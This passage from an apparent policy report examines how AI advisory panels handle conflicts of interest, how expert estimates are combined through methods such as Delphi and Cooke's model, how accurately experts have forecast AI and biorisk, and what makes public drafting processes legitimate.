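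Regulators can also hear from industry without giving it a seat among the assessors. The Commission set up a separate Advisory Forum for this, with 174 members from academia, civil society and business, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The UN has tried something similar, with less separation between industry and the assessors. Common Dreams reported that the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission includes Amazon's chief executive and has Salesforce's as a co-chair. Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the scientific Panel. The ITU convenes the commission, and it also helped to vet the Panel's candidates and lends the Panel staff.

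The Irish Council for Civil Liberties thinks rules about employment miss most of the problem. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the Commission cannot manage conflicts of interest on its panel. It also warns that a company could overturn a decision in court by showing that a panel member was not impartial, as had just happened in a pharmaceuticals case.

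The legal warning is a good reason for strict rules, but the claim about academia is harder to act on. If any past grant from an AI company disqualified a researcher, the Commission would lose many of the people who understand the models, and it would have to treat a student's travel bursary like a salary. A regulator needs to know which ties change people's conclusions.

### Evidence from drug committees

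Medicine has the best data on panel members' conflicts of interest, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs and publishes the votes and the members' financial ties. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 of these meetings in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant had disclosed a conflict, but only about 1% of the members stood aside. The ties were weakly related to the votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margins less favourable to the drugs but would not have reversed the outcome of any meeting.

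Genevieve Pham-Kanter had more data, covering nearly 1,400 voting members between 1997 and 2011, and could separate the kinds of ties. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), she found that the odds of voting for a drug were 1.49 times as high for members whose only financial interest was in the company seeking approval as for members with no ties. The odds were 4.97 times as high for members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's.

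If a member without ties votes yes half the time, the odds of a yes vote are 1 to 1. Odds of 1.49 to 1 mean a 60% chance (1.49/2.49) of a yes vote, and odds of 4.97 to 1 mean an 83% chance. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) pooled the available studies in a *BMJ* review and found that advisory committee reports were about 1.2 times as likely to favour a product when their authors had financial conflicts of interest, though the range of uncertainty just includes no effect. For opinion pieces, the figure was about 2.6. Committees may dilute the bias of individual members, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

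These findings support the EU's decision to concentrate on jobs and contracts, since a close tie to a single company mattered far more than ties spread across several. They don't support excluding everyone who has ever taken industry money. But the findings come from committees that vote yes or no on one product, while the UN Panel writes a text that needs broad agreement. Four members out of 40 rarely change a majority vote, but they can get a sentence softened by objecting to it, and voting records wouldn't show that influence.

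Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the company at the centre of the UN Panel's September brief, and Google and Meta compete with OpenAI. Three of the four insiders therefore had employers with something to gain or lose. Nothing public suggests that any of them influenced the text. A published record of who worked on the brief and who stood aside would settle the matter, which assurances cannot do.

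### Disclosure, review and recusal

A declaration of interests has an effect only if somebody reads it, decides whether the interest matters, and stops the person from working on the subject if it does. Assessment bodies differ in who does each of these jobs.

The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. Anyone can compare a declaration with what else is known about the expert, so journalists and rival companies do some of the checking. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. Experts may be franker when their declarations are confidential, but outsiders then have to trust the committee.

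The EU Panel follows the medicines agency's approach. The Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests with a biography. The declarations cover interests that could reasonably look compromising, including those of close relatives, and members must update them when their circumstances change. The secretariat checks for conflicts, which the Commission considers when it assigns tasks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) adds that the AI Act itself requires the AI Office to manage conflicts actively.

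The UN resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. It doesn't assign anyone to review the disclosures, require their publication or specify when a member must stand aside. Oweke attributes this gap to the negotiations, in which governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague text. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member governments adopts the conflict-of-interest rules. The UN Panel has no plenary, and Guterres told the members at their first meeting to establish their own working methods, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Unless the Assembly steps in, the members therefore decide how to handle their own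 conflicts of interest.

That is hard to reconcile with Guterres's introduction of the members in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, where he said all of them would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution". A member serving in a personal capacity takes no instructions from an employer, but the employer still pays the member's salary and decides on the next promotion.

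### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

A week after the UN Panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had not shown how the Panel was independent of either industry or states (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They said they had no evidence that either had captured the Panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that first proposed the Panel.

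Their best evidence concerns money. The resolution directs the UN to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The preliminary report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain as donors, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate cash from in-kind support. These details matter most for a donor like Spain, which also co-facilitated the resolution and offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. Spain may simply care about the subject, but readers can't judge how much the Panel depends on it without knowing what share of the work it paid for.

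Tucker and colleagues also criticise the choice of subjects. They think the report gives more room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and they note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity. This kind of interest is difficult to regulate, because scientists who have spent years on a danger sincerely believe in it, which no declaration form covers, and a panel without them would know less. Bengio also co-leads LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. A panel can only balance its membership and explain how it picked its topics, and Tucker and colleagues ask for that explanation.

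The critics' objection about evidence is weaker. The Panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, then relied on benchmark scores and on the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete. The critics regard both as evidence from developers or organisations close to them. But METR, which produced the doubling-time estimate, published its code and data, and an outsider has already used them to test it. The objection is stronger for benchmark scores that companies report about their own models.

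Their remedies include public declarations from every member, a standing conflict-of-interest committee, rules on when members should stand aside, and a pooled fund that would stop donors from tying money to particular reports. They also want a barrier between the scientists and the secretariat, because the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat, has its own policies to promote. Governments seem to have shared that worry. Oweke recalls that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to that office and wanted to draw on many UN bodies. The ITU and UNESCO supply staff, but the office's head, Amandeep Gill, is in charge.

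Publishing the declarations would be the easiest of these changes, and the Panel could do it without outside approval. The committee would do more good, because readers can already find on the UN's website that a member works for Meta, but they need a recusal decision to learn what the Panel did about it.

On 25 September, four days after the Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose technology the Panel had assessed. Byline Times, a British newspaper, presented this as the result of its own investigation.

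According to the newspaper's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, with only that word in quotation marks. The resolution obliges members to disclose their conflicts, so a UN official could have used the word to confirm that some had done so, without conceding that any conflict had affected a finding. A tie to a company's donors is also less direct than a salary from the company, and the studies of drug committees did not measure such ties. It is unclear which way one would bias a member, since some early backers of both companies gave money because they feared advanced AI and might welcome an alarming report. Ahmed's allegation is therefore a reason to publish the declarations, but a much weaker reason to distrust the brief, whose factual core came from outside the Panel.

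### Who can dismiss the experts

Conflict-of-interest rules, which protect readers from biased experts, do little to protect experts from the official who appoints them. On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who recommend which vaccines Americans should have and when. Once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts a recommendation, most health insurers have to cover the vaccine without charge.

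Kennedy gave persistent conflicts of interest as his reason for the dismissals, but the committee's recent record offers little support for this. Kanter, who had studied the FDA's committees, reported with colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy's second reason better explains the timing. Members serve overlapping four-year terms, so without the dismissals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

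He named eight replacements two days later, and one withdrew before the first meeting. By the end of June the other seven had voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In December 2025 the enlarged committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccination at birth for every baby. Other bodies stopped relying on its advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and groups of western and north-eastern states began to issue joint advice. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended most of the new appointments, finding that the government had probably broken the law that requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced.

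The committee had most of the protections that critics want for the UN Panel, including public declarations, rules on standing aside and fixed terms. But it had no limit on who could end those terms or why. If the person who enforces a conflict-of-interest rule also wants different advice, they can use the rule to capture the panel.

The EU Panel is better protected. The Commission may dismiss an expert who resigns or who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation lists no power to dismiss one for unwelcome advice. Replacements normally come from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria in the original call, which makes it harder to bring in loyalists. Members' declarations are public, so outsiders can check an accusation against a member. However, all 60 members started together, so their two-year terms end together in 2028, and the Commission could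 then replace them all without dismissing anyone. Overlapping terms would prevent that, but the vaccine committee's experience shows that they work only alongside a bar on arbitrary dismissal.

No single minister can remove the UN Panel's members, whose terms run until February 2029, and the resolution contains no procedure for dismissing them. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027, but the lopsided vote of February 2026 suggests that the Panel's opponents would struggle to win a majority. A government that is one of the Panel's few donors could damage it without a majority by ending its funding, and outsiders could not tell how much damage this would do as long as the amounts donated stay unpublished.

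## How do panels turn disagreement into one judgement, and how accurate is it?

Experts on AI disagree widely, but a government that asks a panel for advice usually wants one answer. The members can negotiate the wording until enough of them accept it, as the UN Panel does. Alternatively, each member can give a number privately, and an organiser can combine the numbers by a rule. This is called *expert elicitation*. Negotiated text is easier to read but can hide how far apart the members were. Elicitation shows how much they differed, but somebody has to choose the rule, and that choice can determine whether a safeguard applies.

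### Negotiated wording

The UN Panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. In the disclaimer to its July 2026 report, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the members had been deliberately cautious and required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. The disclaimer doesn't define "broad", so a finding that 39 members accepted may look the same as one that 28 accepted. Readers also can't tell which findings were left out because too few members agreed.

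Tucker and colleagues, who questioned the Panel's independence, also think it smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to record. They argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that much of the value of such a body comes from showing where they do. They want the Panel to publish what level of agreement counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also want it to use calibrated language, as climate reports do, with words such as "likely" standing for stated ranges of probability.

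They are mostly right. The Panel's September brief recorded the disagreement over human extinction, but it described the views of experts in general and did not say how its own 40 members are divided.

The members are free to differ in public, but this doesn't replace a written record of dissent, because few officials will piece together the views of forty people from press events. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reported on an event in New York where three members spoke on the day the brief came out. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the second. The speakers' emphases differed, but none of them disputed a particular finding or gave a probability.

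Footnotes can also record disagreement. The Safety Report's rules allow one for a nominee who still objects, and the UK government said an earlier version of the report highlighted areas of uncertainty, consensus and dissent. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that a separate advisory council review the UN Panel's annual report and add dissenting footnotes. The council could also change the wording if two-thirds of its members supported the amendment. Footnotes are easy to add and preserve the objection. A two-thirds vote would at least define consensus, but it would also let a council that exists partly to secure political support rewrite the scientists' text.

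### Three experts and one threshold

Suppose a regulator is worried that attackers using AI could shut down every hospital in a region. It has promised to make AI companies check their customers' identities if the yearly chance of such an attack exceeds 2%. Three experts put the chance at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If they negotiated a joint statement, all three might accept "a low but serious risk", and the regulator still wouldn't know whether to require the checks.

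With numbers it can apply a rule, but the common rules give different answers.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Above 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.7% | Yes |
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.03% | No |

The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so the three experts' odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.0104, which converts back to a probability of 1.03%.

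Each rule fits a different idea of why the experts disagree. If only one of the three experts understands the danger and the regulator can't tell which, each has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the plain average gives the correct overall risk. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are estimating the same danger and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because multiplying the estimates lets such errors cancel out.

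The rules also respond differently to extreme answers. If the most worried expert said 20% instead of 10%, the average would rise to 7%, the geometric mean would rise only to 1.3%, and the median would not change. If the least worried expert said 0.001%, the average would stay at 3.7%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.2%. With the other two estimates fixed, any answer above 4.9% from the most worried expert puts the average over the threshold.

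For rare disasters, the plain average is usually better because expected harm rises in proportion to it. But it lets a single member with a strong view, or an interest in the outcome, trigger the rule alone. The regulator can limit this problem by choosing the rule before seeing any estimates and publishing all the estimates afterwards.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Averaging takes the experts' answers as they are. The older methods of elicitation try to improve the answers first.

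Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the *Delphi method* during the Cold War. The experts never meet. Each privately sends the organiser an estimate with reasons. The organiser returns a summary of the estimates and the anonymous arguments, and asks everyone to answer again. After a few rounds, once the answers have mostly settled, the organiser reports the median and the spread. In the hospital case, the expert at 10% might explain that all the region's hospitals depend on one records supplier. If the expert at 1% had not known this and moved to 3%, the median would cross the threshold.

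Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one. But experts may drift towards the middle of the group's answers just because they can see it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers have used Delphi for AI forecasting across several domains, and lists its slowness and the loss of experts between rounds as traditional limitations. Both limitations are serious for a panel trying to keep up with AI.

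The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then discuss the anonymous results with a facilitator, who asks for reasons on both sides and checks that everyone understood the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these, usually with a plain average. The main difference from the UN Panel's weekly meetings is that the experts don't have to agree.

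Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed his *classical model* at Delft in the Netherlands, gave experts unequal weights based on a test.

1. The organiser writes *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will but the experts do not. One might be how many hospitals reported a ransomware attack last March.
2. For each seed question and for the real one, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it lies above the highest.
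3. The organiser scores *calibration*, or how well those percentages match the true answers to the seed questions.
4. The organiser scores *information*, or how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all the plausible values. An expert can be well calibrated but uninformative, for example by giving much the same wide range for every question, with one true answer in ten falling outside it.
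5. The expert's weight is calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

The weight is $w = C \times I$ if $C \ge \alpha$ and zero otherwise, where $C$ is calibration, $I$ is information and $\alpha$ is the cut-off, often 0.05.

To score calibration, the organiser uses the fact that the three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a perfectly calibrated expert, these should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the shares observed on $N$ seed questions $s_i$. The mismatch is

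$$R = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With enough questions, the organiser can read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a hopeless one.

Suppose the three hospital experts answered 20 seed questions each.

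| Estimate of the risk | True answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 1% | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 65% |
| 10% | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

The expert who estimated a 10% risk gets no weight because they were badly overconfident. Half the true answers fell outside their ranges, which should have contained 90% of them. Weighting the three experts' risk estimates gives a combined risk of 0.7%. If the experts who estimated 0.1% and 10% had swapped test results, the combined risk would be 4.2%, and the regulator would have to act.

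Cooke's model therefore shifts the argument from how to average experts' estimates to which seed questions to use. That is an improvement if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real one. Questions about ransomware counts are reasonable seed questions for estimating ordinary attacks on hospitals, but it is much less clear which questions would be suitable for estimating the risk of losing control over AI.

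### How well experts have predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict, has the longest record that can be checked. In 2022 it brought together 169 domain experts and *superforecasters* (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate) to predict threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

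Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in carbon capture, however, predicting that machines would remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

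The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but the institute could not show that it beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Averaging cancels errors that differ between people but not errors they share, and nearly everyone had erred in the same direction on AI.

The tournament also casts doubt on using Cooke's model for the largest risks. How well people did on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about the risk of human extinction or other long-run disasters. Weighting people by their short-run scores would therefore have done little to settle who was right about the long run.

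Later forecasts have been more accurate in some areas. For 2025, the combined forecast in a survey of AI progress was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The one clear exception on the benchmarks was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Judging by the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave, some had not extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing alarming scores.

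*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated survey of the same 339 experts, which lets readers see who changes their mind. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median published on its own shows neither.

The survey's questions can also be hard to interpret. The institute first reported that the experts gave a "rapid" AI scenario a 23% chance of matching the world of 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that readers spotted the error and the institute corrected the wording. People outside a negotiation could not have caught a similar mistake in a negotiated text.

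In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert forecast that the longest software task an AI agent would complete with 80% success by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The experts' view of AI's overall impact by 2040 changed much less. On a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The experts may have been slow to update, or they may have already expected fast progress and so had no reason to revise a long-range forecast when it arrived.

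The clearest miss was in mathematics. In 2025, Murphy's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In November, mathematicians had a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

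Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts see no special problem in the misses since 2022. Events given a 5% probability should happen one time in 20, and these experts count the misses as one large error because progress in one area of AI tends to accompany progress in the rest. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, which starts from how often something happened in the past and adjusts a little, works badly for AI. After four years, the second explanation seems more likely. A panel could act on it with little effort by publishing a plain trend extrapolation beside its members' judgement.

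### Biological risk: evidence in both directions

A capability that arrives early does not always cause the harm experts associate with it. The best-studied case is whether language models help people make dangerous viruses.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. They then asked how this would change if AI reached various abilities. If AI could match the best of five teams of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert said 1.5%.

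Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own reasoning, their estimate should then have risen fivefold.

It apparently did not. After August 2025, the institute asked a new group of 77 people about a similar disaster, and the median was again 0.3%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Because the two groups differed, this is weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that people may not follow their own conditional forecasts once the condition comes true, perhaps because a test seems less impressive after a model has passed it. A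 panel that uses such forecasts to set a threshold should write down in advance what will happen if the threshold is crossed.

An experiment prompted the second survey. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in building a virus. About half could use the internet but no language models. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

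The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The uncertainty range for the ratio of success rates ran from about 0.25 to 2.6. The people with AI got further in most individual steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it was still possible that AI had no effect. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

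Before the results came out, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the people with AI to succeed, about five times the true figure. Superforecasters expected 16% and virologists 40%. The differences between the groups are uncertain because the samples were small, but the virologists were clearly far off despite their knowledge of the subject.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median would rise to 0.7%.

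The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. If everyone in the upper quarter had said 10%, the median would still have been 0.3%. The spread was much narrower in the second survey, after the forecasters had seen the trial's result and each other's answers. As in the Delphi method, there is no way to tell how much of the narrowing came from the evidence and how much from a wish not to stand out.

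*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month as the trial, had a contrasting result. It tested novices on biology problems they could do on a computer. With AI, they beat trained experts on several benchmarks and consistently outperformed people who had only internet search, according to Scale AI, which helped to run the study. The two results are compatible if AI can already supply much of the knowledge but not the manual skill. A panel would probably raise its estimate if it saw only the computer study and lower it if it saw only the laboratory trial.

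Safeguards can also change an estimate. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An assessment may therefore need updating when a law changes, even if the models stay the same.

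### Breaking the risk into parts

Evidence is easier to use if the experts have said which part of the problem it bears on. The three hospital experts might each have multiplied the same three factors: the number of serious attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the chance that a successful one spreads to the whole region.

| Expert | Attempts | Chance of success | Chance of spread | Yearly risk (approx.) |
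|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| B | 10 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Experts B and C disagree only about how often attacks succeed, which a trial like Hong and colleagues' can measure. If the trial found 1%, C's estimate would fall to 1%, and the average of the three would be 0.7%. If it found 10%, A's estimate would rise to 1% and B's to 10%, and the average would be 7%. In either case, the average, the median and the geometric mean would be on the same side of the 2% threshold, so the choice of rule would no longer matter. A and B would still disagree about spread, but the regulator would not have to resolve that before acting.

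Researchers are trying to build such models for AI. Jackson and colleagues compare one proposal based on detailed scenarios with another based on Bayesian networks. They also point to FAIR, a cybersecurity framework that splits a risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. It then runs simulations using the range experts give for each factor. Jackson and colleagues warn that FAIR assumes human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable. Most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios.

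*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* turns the results of capability tests into an estimate of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own low, middle and high estimates, which the report shows beside its author's. Publishing the estimates separately lets readers see which conclusions depend on one person's assumptions. However, the report calls for better underlying evidence, and a model of this kind can make a guess look like a measurement. Breaking the risk into parts is mainly useful for showing which guess to test next.

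### AI systems as experts and stakeholders

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions, such as elections and economic data. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though it used human forecasts from 2024. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by an insignificant 0.26 points per question.

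A team of all 274 bots in that contest did far worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points. Choosing forecasters by their record, as Cooke proposed, seems to help when the new questions resemble the ones used to judge that record.

AI forecasting appeals to panels because it is fast. An AI system can redo a forecast every day, while a Delphi exercise takes weeks and loses participants along the way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a "Real-Time AI Delphi", in which AI helps the experts build a consensus and may ease both problems.

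But risk assessments depend on questions that AI forecasters do not yet answer well. Astral Codex Ten describes tests from about a year earlier in which they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic becomes if a safeguard fails. Nobody has shown that they can forecast decades ahead. Like human forecasters, they have also tended to underestimate progress in AI, and telling a system to assume rapid progress only makes it raise all its estimates without working through the consequences. Replacing a panel with AI forecasters today would give faster answers, but they would underestimate AI progress in much the same way.

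AI systems can also simulate the people a technology affects. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had a language model list the stakeholders in a companion chatbot, then ask each simulated stakeholder who else was involved. The simulated stakeholders exchanged ideas about risks, and the researchers favoured ideas from those who linked otherwise separate groups. On a five-point scale, the resulting ideas scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than a single model's list, and no lower for plausibility.

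The researchers then gave either this list or one by 45 AI practitioners to 11 teams of young chatbot users from non-Western countries. The teams given the AI-generated list then identified more risks, especially ones that affect society as a whole. Zhou and colleagues present the tool as a way to prepare for talks with affected communities, not to replace them. They measured whether the ideas were new and plausible, which is little evidence of whether the risks are real or how likely they are. A simulated nurse might also suggest a danger that the hospital's managers had overlooked, but it could not correct the managers from experience of the ward, and the real nurses would have had no say in the result.

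## What makes an open drafting process transparent and effective?

The real nurses would have a say only if somebody invited them, showed them a draft and dealt with their comments. Governments and standards bodies often promise this when they write rules for AI, but an organiser can hold dozens of meetings, count hundreds of comments and still ignore what people said. Research on older processes in other fields helps show which features make a difference.

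### What research says about legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines how scientific advice reached decision makers in fields such as US water management, North Atlantic fisheries and El Niño forecasting. Advice influenced decisions only when its users judged that it met scientific standards (credibility), bore on a choice they faced (salience) and came from a fair process (legitimacy). Each audience judges for itself, so a ministry may accept a report that a trade union rejects.

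Doing well on two of the criteria does not make up for failing the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was intended mainly for the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty, but its scientists answered questions that hardly interested the parties, who largely ignored it. Efforts to improve one quality can also damage another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Similarly, the UN Panel's four company employees add knowledge but somewhat reduce trust in the panel.

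Political scientists traditionally judged the EU's decisions by whether citizens took part in them ("input") and whether the decisions worked ("output"). In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt added "throughput", the quality of the process in between. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge throughput by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

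Schmidt and Wood argue that throughput, the quality of the process itself, cannot be traded against results or participation, although scholars often assume that those two can make up for each other. Running a consultation badly can discredit a good rule, but running it well cannot make up for a rule that fails to protect anyone. They also warn against treating their four criteria as a checklist, since inviting many more businesses makes a process more open but may make it less balanced.

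The least favorable evidence comes from *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which draws on a decade of research by MSI Integrity into 40 initiatives in which companies and civil society set standards together, for products such as coffee and palm oil and for issues such as free expression online. Among the initiatives that disclosed the make-up of their main decision-making body, 98% had both industry and civil society on it, but only 13% included the people the standards were meant to protect. Reformers generally needed companies' support to change anything, and delays used up a larger share of campaign groups' small budgets than of companies' budgets. Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years.

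MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives were useful for learning and building trust but had failed to hold companies to account, and that governments still needed to regulate. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, where the research began, published a reply whose title warned against dismissing such initiatives too soon. The findings about participation probably apply to AI rules better than those about enforcement, because most of these initiatives were voluntary and a company could leave if it disliked a demand. When a process fills in the details of a law, a company that leaves still has to obey the law.

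### Six practices an outsider can check

In April 2024 more than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended a meeting on internet governance in São Paulo, in person or online. Their statement, NETmundial+10 (2024), contains 13 guidelines and 12 recommended steps for running a multistakeholder process. The participants wanted the guidelines to help people recognise processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name".

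Several of the guidelines are hard to test, since almost any organiser could claim to treat stakeholders "fairly and equitably". Others are more precise, especially the step in which organisers report how they considered each input and why. Together with the research on legitimacy, they suggest six practices that an outsider can check for.

| Practice | What an outsider should find | What can happen without it |
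|---|---|---|
| Published drafts | Every version, with the changes marked | A safeguard disappears and nobody knows when |
| Written answers to comments | A reason for accepting or rejecting each main point | Organisers count the comments and ignore them |
| Public list of participants and meetings | Who met the drafters, when and about what | Nobody can compare one group's access with another's |
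| Stated rule for deciding | Who writes the text, who approves it and what ends a deadlock | The people with the most time win |
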